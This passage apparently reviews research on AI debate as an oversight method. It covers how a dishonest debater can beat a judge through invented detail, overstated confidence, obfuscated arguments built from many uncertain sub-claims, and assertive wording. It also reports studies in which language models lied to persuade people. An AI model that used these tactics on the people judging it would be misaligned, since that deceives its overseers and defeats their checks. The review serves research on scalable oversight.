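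A debater with the true answer may also lie in its favour. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people and language models argue for assigned answers in conversation. When the assigned answer was true, the human persuaders still made false statements in 35% of conversations, for example that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. GPT-5 did so in 4.8%, mostly by getting a detail wrong inside a correct argument. Nearly half of these cases concerned whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size, a question on which GPT-5 overstated the height of Mount Everest several times over. The blog post *briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* points out that the case for debate rests on the assumption that correct arguments are the best way to defend a true position. A judge who likes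 detail and doesn't check it would reward invented detail from both sides.

A stricter requirement is that the debater also says only what it believes. *Writeup*, a report on early debate experiments with people, describes such a debater as one who "defends the correct answer and is honest throughout". This debater can't invent evidence or exaggerate its certainty, but it may still choose which of its beliefs to mention. The strictest requirement removes that choice too, because the debater must also volunteer its doubts and the weak points in its case.

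In the museum example, a debater that argues for the true answer but is free to lie could invent a receipt and go from 4 to 6, while one that says only what it believes stays at 4. Now suppose a 1965 catalogue lists the painting in a private collection, and the opponent has missed it. This misleading fact would take 1.5 off the true side's case. A debater that must volunteer weak points would mention it and drop to 2.5, level with the liar.

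Admitting doubt can also hurt a debater when the judge rewards whoever sounds closer to the truth on each claim. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), give the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. In 98 cases out of 100, a debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. But stating doubt can protect a debater. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater needs to find only one flaw in its opponent's case, which would be unfair to an opponent whose argument combines many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point can be attacked only if the debater who made it overstated it. They add that this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

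### What holds a liar back

A debater arguing for a false answer has to make it fit with everything else they say and with whatever the judge already knows, whereas true statements never contradict one another. For some false answers, this is nearly impossible. In one question used by Jones and colleagues, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the task is to say on which day it will reach half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. A model told to argue for day 5 admitted the truth in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, the models conceded in 8% of conversations when arguing for a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 when arguing for a true one.

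Among people who had started out disagreeing, the models persuaded 71% when they held their position and 8% when they conceded. But the models never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions, so only some falsehoods are hard to defend consistently. The newer model, GPT-5, never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then dropped the questions that led to the most concessions, but this explains only part of the difference, because GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false-answer conversations on the remaining questions.

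A liar can avoid contradicting itself by staying vague and later claiming whichever meaning is convenient. Barnes and Christiano saw this in debates between people, and proposed cross-examination as a remedy for AI debaters. The experimenter saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which does not know what has been said since. The debater then has to settle the details of its story in advance or risk having its copy contradict it.

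If one exposed flaw loses the debate, every invented point gives the opponent another claim to attack, which limits how many lies are worth telling. This partly offsets the advantage of having more things to say, but only if the judge can recognise a good refutation and the liar eventually runs out of convincing replies. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* concedes that if a dishonest player can argue forever, a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. It favours the weaker assumption that convincing dishonest replies are harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

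Evidence that the judge can check constrains a lying debater the most. OpenAI built a website where people could try a debate about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the photograph and the debaters could lie about anything, but each of them could reveal one real pixel. A liar can pick a misleading pixel but can't change its colour, so both debaters have exactly the same pixels to choose from, and which debater those pixels favour depends on the photograph.

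### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

These constraints weaken when refuting a claim takes more work than making it. A debater can cite a nonexistent study in one line, and its opponent may need a paragraph to cast doubt on it. Barnes and Christiano found a version of this that is harder to counter, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem, when they tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. The dishonest debater gives a long argument with a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

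Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic, where "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, only the second assertion is false, and if A is false, only the first is. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion to attack.

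The debater then defends each of the two claims in a similar way. To support a claim X, it picks another uncertain statement C and asserts "C implies X" and "if C implies X, then X". When X is true, both are true. When X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on C. The two claims become four and then eight, with exactly one false claim each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and someone who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

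The debater in this example never has to assert anything it thinks is probably false, so a rule against stating things one disbelieves would not stop it. It thinks each of the 1,024 claims has a better than 99.9% chance of being true, although it knows that they can't all be true. Its advantage comes from being free to defend a false conclusion rather than to tell individual lies.

In ordinary language, the strategy is less precise. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support its answer easily.

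A judge might hope to recognise such arguments by their structure. Barnes and Christiano consider the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none by picking a number X and asserting that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can't say which half is false without factoring the number. In this case, though, the honest debater can reasonably reply that its own proof relies on a standard test, whose mistakes would be much easier to find than the factors, so the lack of any known mistake counts in its favour. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice.

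They found no such reply for their physics problems, which involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments about these problems were also long. Some had around 30 steps, with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any of many steps could have undermined the whole argument. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees that it is complicated and hears one debater say it is very unlikely to contain a flaw and the other say it probably does. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

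Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the claim that nobody can find them rests mainly on their own attempts. They also thought the trick matters less in free-form debates, where a liar can already be ambiguous, change the subject or misrepresent the opponent. They concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong.

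*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats obfuscated arguments as an open problem and notes that a debater facing one can do no better than guess at random. Buhl and colleagues explain that this matters for safety because the verdict can then differ from the one a judge would reach after seeing the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Under its protocol, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, whereas earlier protocols could force the honest debater to solve an intractable problem. The proof depends on "certain stability assumptions", so the guarantee covers only arguments that meet them.

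### Whether true answers persuade better

Nearly all of this reasoning is about what debaters could do, but Jones and colleagues measured whether people are harder to persuade of false answers. They wrote 30 two-answer questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing ones that people often got wrong. Participants answered all 30 and rated their confidence, then discussed five with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. When the adviser was a language model, its instructions allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the adviser built up a record of being always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

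| Experiment | Adviser | Were participants told the right answers? | Question in the fifth conversation | Participants who switched, by the adviser's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were unsure about | Always right 95%, half right 80%, always wrong 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | GPT-4.5 | No | One they were unsure about | Always right 90%, half right 88%, always wrong 89% |
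| 3 (420 students, about half of whom got a one-line hint with no conversation) | GPT-4.5 | Half of them | The one they had answered correctly with most confidence | Conversations with feedback: always right 67%, always wrong 21%. Without feedback: always right 38%, always wrong 48% |
| 4 (263 adults online) | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | One they were confident about | GPT-5: always right 90%, half right 55%. Person: always right 51%, half right 45% |

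People who learned the right answers became more wary of an adviser with a bad record, but people who didn't learn them showed no sign of this. In Experiment 3, the difference between the consistently wrong adviser (48%) and the consistently right one (38%) is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.35), so it isn't good evidence that bad advice earned more trust. Both advisers were arguing for a false answer at that point, so the figures compare the advisers' reputations, not true claims with false ones.

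Jones and colleagues combined the first conversations from all four experiments, before the adviser had any record, with the last ones from the three experiments in which the final answer could be either true or false. In these 677 conversations, the models persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71% of the time. This advantage for true answers was about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% sure of their original answer and about 17 points among people who had been 90% sure. Almost all of the difference came from people who were confident and right, who were hard to talk out of their answer. People who were confident and wrong were nearly as easy to persuade as people who were unsure.

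The advantage also depended on conversation. With the one-line hints in Experiment 3, which only stated an answer, false answers did no worse than true ones (32% against 25%, among people who received no feedback). These comparisons were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not specified them in advance. Without the few conversations in which the model conceded, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the effect of confidence remained.

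Arguing for the truth gave almost no advantage with people who were unsure, as a judge in a debate usually is. Confidence was also an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. But participants heard only one side, so the study shows how little an unsure person can do alone against a persuasive model and doesn't measure what an opponent could have exposed.

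The models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer and in 7% of those in which they argued for a true one. They did about equally well with unsure participants whichever side they argued, so lying may have roughly made up for the lack of a true case. We can't tell from the study which statements persuaded people. Flattery and misleading statements were correlated with success, but that doesn't show they caused it, and the coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

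Even the advantage that did appear may come from the debater believing its answer rather than from the answer being true. A language model arguing for the true answer is usually arguing for the one it would have given anyway. This would fit Carro and colleagues' finding that models were more persuasive when defending their own beliefs. Yet when those models could choose a side and were given a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they tended to choose the judge's side.

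The human advisers in Experiment 4 answered the questions themselves before the researchers assigned them a side, so we can separate the effect of an answer being true from the effect of the adviser believing it, at least a little. Those arguing for a true answer succeeded about equally often whether they had got the question right (55%) or wrong (57%), which suggests that a true answer can help even an advocate who doesn't believe it. Advisers did worst when arguing for a false answer they had rejected, winning only 26% of those final conversations.

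## Confidence, fluency and technical language

The two debaters' options differ most plainly in how much confidence they can express, because an honest debater can't claim to be surer than it is, while its opponent can claim any degree of certainty.

### Seventy per cent against ninety-five

Suppose the honest debater truthfully tells the judge it is 70% sure of its answer, and the dishonest debater says it is 95% sure of the other answer. The judge knows nothing about the subject, so it treats both statements as evidence and adds their log-odds. The honest claim adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the true answer, and the dishonest claim adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the false one. The total is about −2.10, so the judge gives the true answer a probability of about 11%.

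Adding up the claims is the right rule under Bayes' theorem when a judge has no prior opinion and hears from two independent, *calibrated* experts. An expert is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. The rule fails here because the dishonest debater's 95% has nothing to do with how often that debater is right. A more cautious judge might instead average the two debaters' probabilities for the true answer, but 70% and 5% average to 37.5%, so the judge would still pick the false answer.

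The honest debater can bring the judge back to 50% by also claiming 95%, but only by being dishonest about its confidence. Each side then gains by claiming slightly more than the other, so both end up at the highest figure the judge will credit. The judge hears the same number from both sides in every debate and learns nothing from it, whereas the honest 70% gave some indication of how strong the evidence was.

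The handicap depends on how sure the honest debater is. When the liar claims the same 95%, the true answer gets 7% if the honest debater states 60%, 32% if it states 90%, and 84% if it states 99%, at least until the liar raises its own claim. So candour hurts the honest debater most on questions where a well-informed speaker still has doubts, which include many of the questions people want debate for.

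### Making a confident liar pay

A judge who later learns the right answer can penalise confident mistakes, for example with the logarithmic score. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that a speaker gave to the right answer, so a perfect score is zero. The honest debater gave the right answer 70% and scores −0.36. The dishonest debater gave the wrong answer 95%, which left 5% for the right one, and scores −3.0.

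The score also discourages a sincere debater from exaggerating. A debater that is 70% sure of its answer has an expected score of −0.61 if it says 70% and −0.93 if it says 95%, so it does best by stating its actual confidence.

However, the reward for winning can outweigh the score. Suppose a debater earns 1 for a win, plus its logarithmic score whenever somebody checks the answer. In the example, raising the false claim from 50% to 95% lifts the dishonest debater's chance of winning from 30% to 89%, a gain of 0.59, but lowers its score by 2.3 points if the answer is checked. Claiming 95% is therefore worse than claiming 50% only if somebody checks more than about one debate in four, and even then a figure in between might earn more than 50% would. Researchers want debate for questions whose answers nobody can readily check, so the rate would be close to zero for those questions. They could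 mix in questions with known answers, but a debater that recognised them could be honest on those and still claim high confidence on the rest.

People apply a rough version of this penalty without any formula. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which a mistake in testimony damaged the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of hesitant ones. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment about a car accident in which readers at first believed the confident witness more. They believed the unconfident witness more after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident. A judge may therefore not need to know the answer to the main question, as long as it can catch a debater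 being sure of something false along the way.

Without such a slip, people take confidence at face value. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that this is because people assume confidence is a valid cue to whether a speaker is right, until they see evidence of the speaker's calibration. The assumption is often sound for sincere speakers. According to *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a review of how people assess other people's memories, an eyewitness's confidence predicts the accuracy of an identification fairly well when police collect it under good conditions. The same review reports that a witness's confidence appears to have a modest effect on whether people believe them.

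It takes attention to discount the confidence of someone who has been confidently wrong before. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a study of preschool children, describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. The first was confident both times, while the second was confident when right and unsure when wrong. Adults later trusted the second witness, but five- and six-year-olds trusted the first, as did adults distracted by another mental task. Someone judging a long debate in an unfamiliar field may respond more like the distracted adults.

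AI debate also makes it harder for a judge to build up a record of each debater's reliability. A witness has a past, but a judge typically sees two anonymous debaters, and in the original proposal both are copies of one model. That model's record would cover both the debates in which it argued for the truth and those in which it didn't. The judge can use a record formed within a single debate, but this requires claims it can check and an opponent that points them out.

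### How readers respond to assertive wording

Debaters rarely express their confidence in percentages, instead using words like "clearly" or "I'm not certain", and researchers have measured how such words affect readers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and with uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, another rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the real error rate.

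The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but we can't tell from this which caused the other, since better answers may also sound surer. Hosking and colleagues' own checks weren't strictly unbiased either. The raters saw no debate, so nobody pointed out the errors they had missed.

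For AI judges, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes close to testing the arithmetic above. The researchers took 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and added confident phrases, hedges or nothing to each answer. They then asked five models to pick the correct one. The wrong answers were really wrong, although no debater was trying to win with them. Results for three of the judges were as follows:

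| Wording of the right answer | Wording of the wrong answer | Llama-3-8B picks the right answer | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Confident | Confident | 78.6% | 79.2% | 92.8% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 78.9% | 81.0% | 93.1% |
| Confident | Hedged | 89.4% | 88.4% | 94.8% |
| Hedged | Confident | 52.2% | 63.4% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 58.0% | 88.3% |

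When both answers used the same kind of wording, accuracy barely changed. Many individual verdicts changed, 22% of them for Llama-3-8B when both answers hedged, but about as many became right as became wrong, as the contest model predicts. When only one answer hedged, verdicts shifted towards the other. For Llama-3-8B, confident wording on the right answer and a hedge on the wrong one added 0.92 to the log-odds of a correct verdict, while the reverse subtracted 1.12. The bias was therefore about equally strong in both directions, and the loss of accuracy came from the difference in wording. The bias was much weaker in GPT-4o, at +0.27 and −0.40.

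The last row matters most for an honest debater, because these judges mostly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones and liked hedged ones least. A dishonest debater can therefore state its false answer plainly, without insisting that it is certain, while the honest debater weakens its own case by admitting doubt.

Human judges in the same study seemed unaffected by hedging, with an accuracy of 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. But they had a reference answer to compare with, so they had little need of other cues. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to judge the facts for themselves, as a debate judge does. The AI judges marked hedged answers down even with the reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged.

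All these AI judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the weakness persists. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far the probability of the verdict moved. With an ordinary prompt, it moved by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. One alternative prompting method reduced the shift to at most 2 points, while another raised it to between 8 and 14. None of these tests used text that a debater had optimised against the method that reduced the shift.

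### Confident debaters who are wrong

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because people often believe the wrong answers. One model explained the right answer neutrally, and another defended a wrong one in emotional language without expressing any doubt. Each wrote a single speech, and a third model of the same family picked a winner. As judges, small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters sometimes chose the wrong answer, and one of them was quite sure of its verdict even when mistaken.

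Only the model defending the falsehood had instructions to persuade, and neither model could reply to the other. The experiment shows that a judge can fall for a confident liar who faces a restrained opponent. It can't show what would happen if both were confident, which is the comparison needed to measure the exploitation gap. The same limit applies to examples from a test of AI judges in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). In one, the wrong answer is that "it is an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death, while the right answer is a plain sentence.

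The honest side in these examples is more restrained than many real models would be. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy motions between ten models and asked each model after every speech to estimate privately its chance of winning. The average estimate started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the last round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Models that debated a copy of themselves, and had been told that their chance was exactly 50%, still ended with an average estimate of 57.1%.

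These motions had no right answer, and confidence about winning is different from confidence about a fact, but the result still suggests that arguing a case makes a model surer of it. That would have two opposing effects in the example of 70% against 95%. A sincere debater whose belief rises to 83% is at less of a disadvantage, because it can honestly say 83%. But if the debater on the wrong side also becomes surer, neither is lying and the judge can't tell them apart by their confidence.

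A judge might do better to look at a debater's internal confidence, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its own words as it writes, since these are harder to fake than a confident tone. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these probabilities reveal serious reasoning failures in an exchange between two models. It measures this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound case, so 0.5 is guesswork. The AUROC was 0.804 for the model that built the argument and 0.634 for the model that checked it. However, an AI judge decided what counted as a failure, and the results cover only one kind of task, grading with a rubric. Training could also teach a debater to be internally confident in false claims.

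Confidence can also cause problems when judges deliberate together. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), panels of judges discussed a debate before deciding. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the correct minority had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests, from a few cases, that when models deliberate as judges, those with a more dominant tone pull others towards plausible but fallacious arguments.

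### Fluent arguments for a side the debater rejects

Neither side can gain much advantage from fluency in the narrow sense of correct, readable sentences. Hosking and colleagues studied which kinds of errors lowered people's ratings, and fluency errors had no measurable effect because they appeared in less than 1% of the answers.

Clarity and the use of evidence can still vary with the side a model has to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, measured both on questions without a right answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each of 300 questions five times, and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated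 each other in every pairing, with three speeches of about 200 words each, and the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, o3 had the highest rating (+110.7) and Gemini the lowest (−88.3). All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they believed than when they argued against it, with or without an opponent.

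A second test suggested the opposite. For each question, the researchers sampled three arguments in which a model defended its own view and three in which it argued against that view. GPT-5-chat then compared them in pairs without knowing which was which. It more often judged the arguments against the model's own view to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). Those arguments also attacked the opponent a little more.

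The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may seem better made. They say it is unclear whether this applies to AI systems. The two results are compatible even without this explanation, because the tests measured different things. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which side of a question was right after hearing both debaters, while GPT-5-chat compared single arguments on one quality at a time.

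Haiku also seems to have based its decisions mostly on the question itself. It chose the same side of a given question in 84.5% of the simultaneous debates, regardless of which models were arguing or which side each defended. If a judge leans by 1 in log-odds towards a view that a debater shares, and better writing on the other side is worth 0.5, the debater arguing for its own belief wins 62% of the time despite giving the weaker speech.

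It is doubtful that the debaters' Elo advantage came from believing the side they defended. The four models tended to settle moral conflicts the same way, for example by putting obedience to the law above keeping a promise. When two models share a view, the same side counts as "their own belief" whichever model defends it. The Elo gap may therefore exist because that side was easier to argue or because the judge already favoured it, rather than because the debaters were sincere.

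In the 2026 follow-up by Carro and colleagues, unlike in that study, one debater defended a true statement and the other a false one. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they argued about little-known scientific and technological developments in speeches of up to 100 words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while judges who heard a single adviser did not improve. Weaker AI judges mostly made no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The researchers assigned the sides and did not measure which arguments were clearer, so the results don't show whether better-written false cases made the judges less accurate.

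### Technical language and false precision

Technical vocabulary alone has shown little effect on people. When Liu and colleagues added jargon to one side of a debate, human verdicts moved 7.2 points towards that side, which was not statistically significant. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, although the researchers themselves found fewer errors in the complex answers. People did rate complex answers more highly, with a correlation of 0.53 between complexity and overall quality.

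Technical terms usually come with details, however, and a debater who is free to invent details has an advantage. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests AI judges for a range of biases, defines concreteness bias as a preference for specific details, including numbers and complex terminology. *BiasScope* (2026), which presents a method for finding biases automatically, found that the small model Qwen3-8B favours answers that look precise even when the details are wrong.

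*The Judge Can Debias Itself* gives an example of how such a preference can favour the false answer. The question is what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, so an honest debater has few figures to quote and no dramatic study to cite. The wrong answer is that phones die, and it cites a 2021 paper that documented this.

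## Choosing the most persuasive arguments: what happens to judge accuracy

Hardly any of the wrong answers in those tests came from a model that was competing to persuade the judge. Debate training would produce such models. Researchers can study them in advance by making debaters more persuasive, without telling the judge which answer is true, and measuring how often the judge still chooses correctly.

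### Two ways to apply pressure

The simplest method is best-of-N. A model writes N versions of an argument, a scorer rates how persuasive each is, and the debater delivers the top-rated version. The model doesn't change.

The pressure grows with N in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has written 50 arguments and the scorer has ranked them. A debater draws *n* of them at random, putting each back before the next draw, and keeps the best. Its chance of delivering the argument ranked *r* from the bottom is

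(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw beats that argument, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse than it. The debater uses the best argument in the pool 2% of the time with one draw, 18% with 10 draws and 33% with 20.

Best-of-N selects among arguments the model already writes, so it helps a debater more when those arguments vary more in persuasiveness. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 16 arguments is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the standard deviation, in log-odds, is 0.3 for the debater with the true answer and 0.5 for its opponent, whose arguments vary more because it can invent things. Best-of-16 then adds about 0.5 to the true side's persuasiveness and 0.9 to the false side's, which lowers a judge's accuracy from 73% to 66%.

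The other method changes the model. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had copies of one model debate each other. Whenever the copy they were training had a turn, it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over all the endings that followed from the speech. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model more likely to produce the higher-reward speech of each pair.

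Ordinary DPO uses only which of two responses was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. With their settings, the target probability of preferring a speech that scored 0.7 over one that scored 0.5 was about 80%, and for 0.9 against 0.1 it was above 99%. This kind of training can teach a model habits that work on the judge whatever the question, whereas best-of-N selects each speech separately.

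### Measuring which side gains more

When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy wins and the other loses, however persuasive the model becomes. But its persuasiveness can affect how often the copy arguing for the true answer wins, which is the judge's accuracy.

Researchers can also give one model two Elo ratings, one for arguing for the true answer and one for arguing for the false answer. Judge accuracy in self-play then depends only on the difference between the ratings. Suppose the true side starts 100 points ahead, which gives 64% accuracy. If selection raises both ratings by 100 points, accuracy stays at 64%. If the true side gains 100 points but the false side gains only 60, accuracy rises to 69%. If the false side gains 140 instead, accuracy falls to 59%.

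These figures combine all the effects of selection, including better evidence and more persuasive style. The true side's lead could grow because it found better evidence, even while the false side gained more from the judge's preference for confident prose. The studies also assign each debater an answer to defend, so the true side can exaggerate as freely as its opponent.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

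*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used comprehension questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. The debaters could read the science-fiction story each question was about, but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, over three rounds with speeches of up to 150 words. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

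The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models by varying N in best-of-N sampling and by having another model criticise drafts for the debater to revise. GPT-4-Turbo rated the arguments during selection and also judged the tournament, so selection favoured arguments that appealed to the judge. It had not read the story in either role.

Models earned higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. In self-play debates on new questions, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The trend also held with two other models as judges.

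When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Base pick the arguments instead of GPT-4-Turbo, the judge became less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. This suggests that selection did not work mainly by exploiting GPT-4-Turbo's particular weaknesses, because a scorer with different preferences should then have reduced accuracy less.

One of their measurements makes this success harder to explain. The scorer's ratings varied more among the false side's 16 candidate arguments than among the true side's, and in the example above, greater variation gave the false side the larger gain. Possibly the true side's variation was understated because the ratings were probabilities, which compress differences near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the log-odds, more than the 0.61 added by going from 40% to 55%.

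Selection alone doesn't explain the rise in accuracy, because the strongest predictor of a debater's rating was the underlying model, and a better model presumably also reads the story better. Accuracy rose with persuasiveness in a narrower comparison of best-of-N debaters, but that comparison still combined two models. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among the strongest debaters.

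Khan and colleagues also tested human judges, using GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-16. For comparison, they ran *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge can question the model.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People were less accurate when they judged two weaker debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 and one on GPT-3.5. Their accuracy was nearly the same for both, although the AI judges had rated the Claude debater far higher. People and models therefore seem to find different things persuasive, and a debater that has learned to persuade an AI judge may not have learned to persuade a person.

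### Smaller gains elsewhere

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the rest, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any advantage had to come from the debaters' greater ability.

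In this experiment, the debating model wrote four arguments and chose the best one itself (best-of-4). This raised its rating but made no significant difference to judge accuracy. That would happen if selection helped the correct and incorrect sides equally, although a small difference would be hard to detect when choosing from only four arguments. Because best-of-N is a stand-in for training, the researchers called the result a mildly negative sign.

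They also compared five debaters, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. All five did better when arguing for the right answer. On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as the debaters became more skilled, and the judge became more accurate. On tasks without a hidden article, the advantage showed no clear trend, and the debaters differed little in rating or in the judge accuracy they produced. The researchers suggest that a judge who can think about the question directly depends less on what the debaters say.

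Arnesen and colleagues again hid the stories from the judge when they used preference training (DPO) on a debater. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on speeches from 1,252 questions and tested it on 433 others. They had also fine-tuned the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, to calibrate its confidence better. Before DPO, the debater won 31% of its debates against versions of itself from other stages of training. By the end of DPO, it won 67%. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although nobody had told the debater which answers were right.

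Accuracy averaged 77% across the stages. Around that level, a change of 4 percentage points is about 0.2 in log-odds, which is small compared with the large rise in the debater's win rate. Most of the gain in persuasiveness was therefore common to both sides and cancelled out, but the remainder favoured the true answer.

The debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before training, which may be why they helped the judge. Direct rebuttal seems to have mattered little. In a comparison called double consultancy, the judge read speeches for both answers by models that had never seen each other's arguments, and was right 75% of the time. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-turn debates.

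### What held the false side back

As debaters improved in these studies, judge accuracy rose on the task with hidden stories and changed little on the others. This suggests that liars don't always gain more from persuasion, but all these experiments limited what a debater with the false answer could do.

The verified quotations mattered most. A debater can choose a misleading passage, but it can't add a sentence to the story. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, the judge became less accurate, which they attribute to the debater defending the false answer being able to lie more easily. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, accuracy was much higher than with both. They concede that without a way to verify quotations, a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge couldn't find out.

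With this tool, selecting a debater for persuasiveness also selects it for finding good passages. The true side still had much room to improve at this. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong and found that in 67% of them the debater with the right answer had used its evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In the contest model, selection raised *t*, the true side's advantage in evidence. A debater that already finds the best passage every time would gain less from further selection, which might then mostly improve its style.

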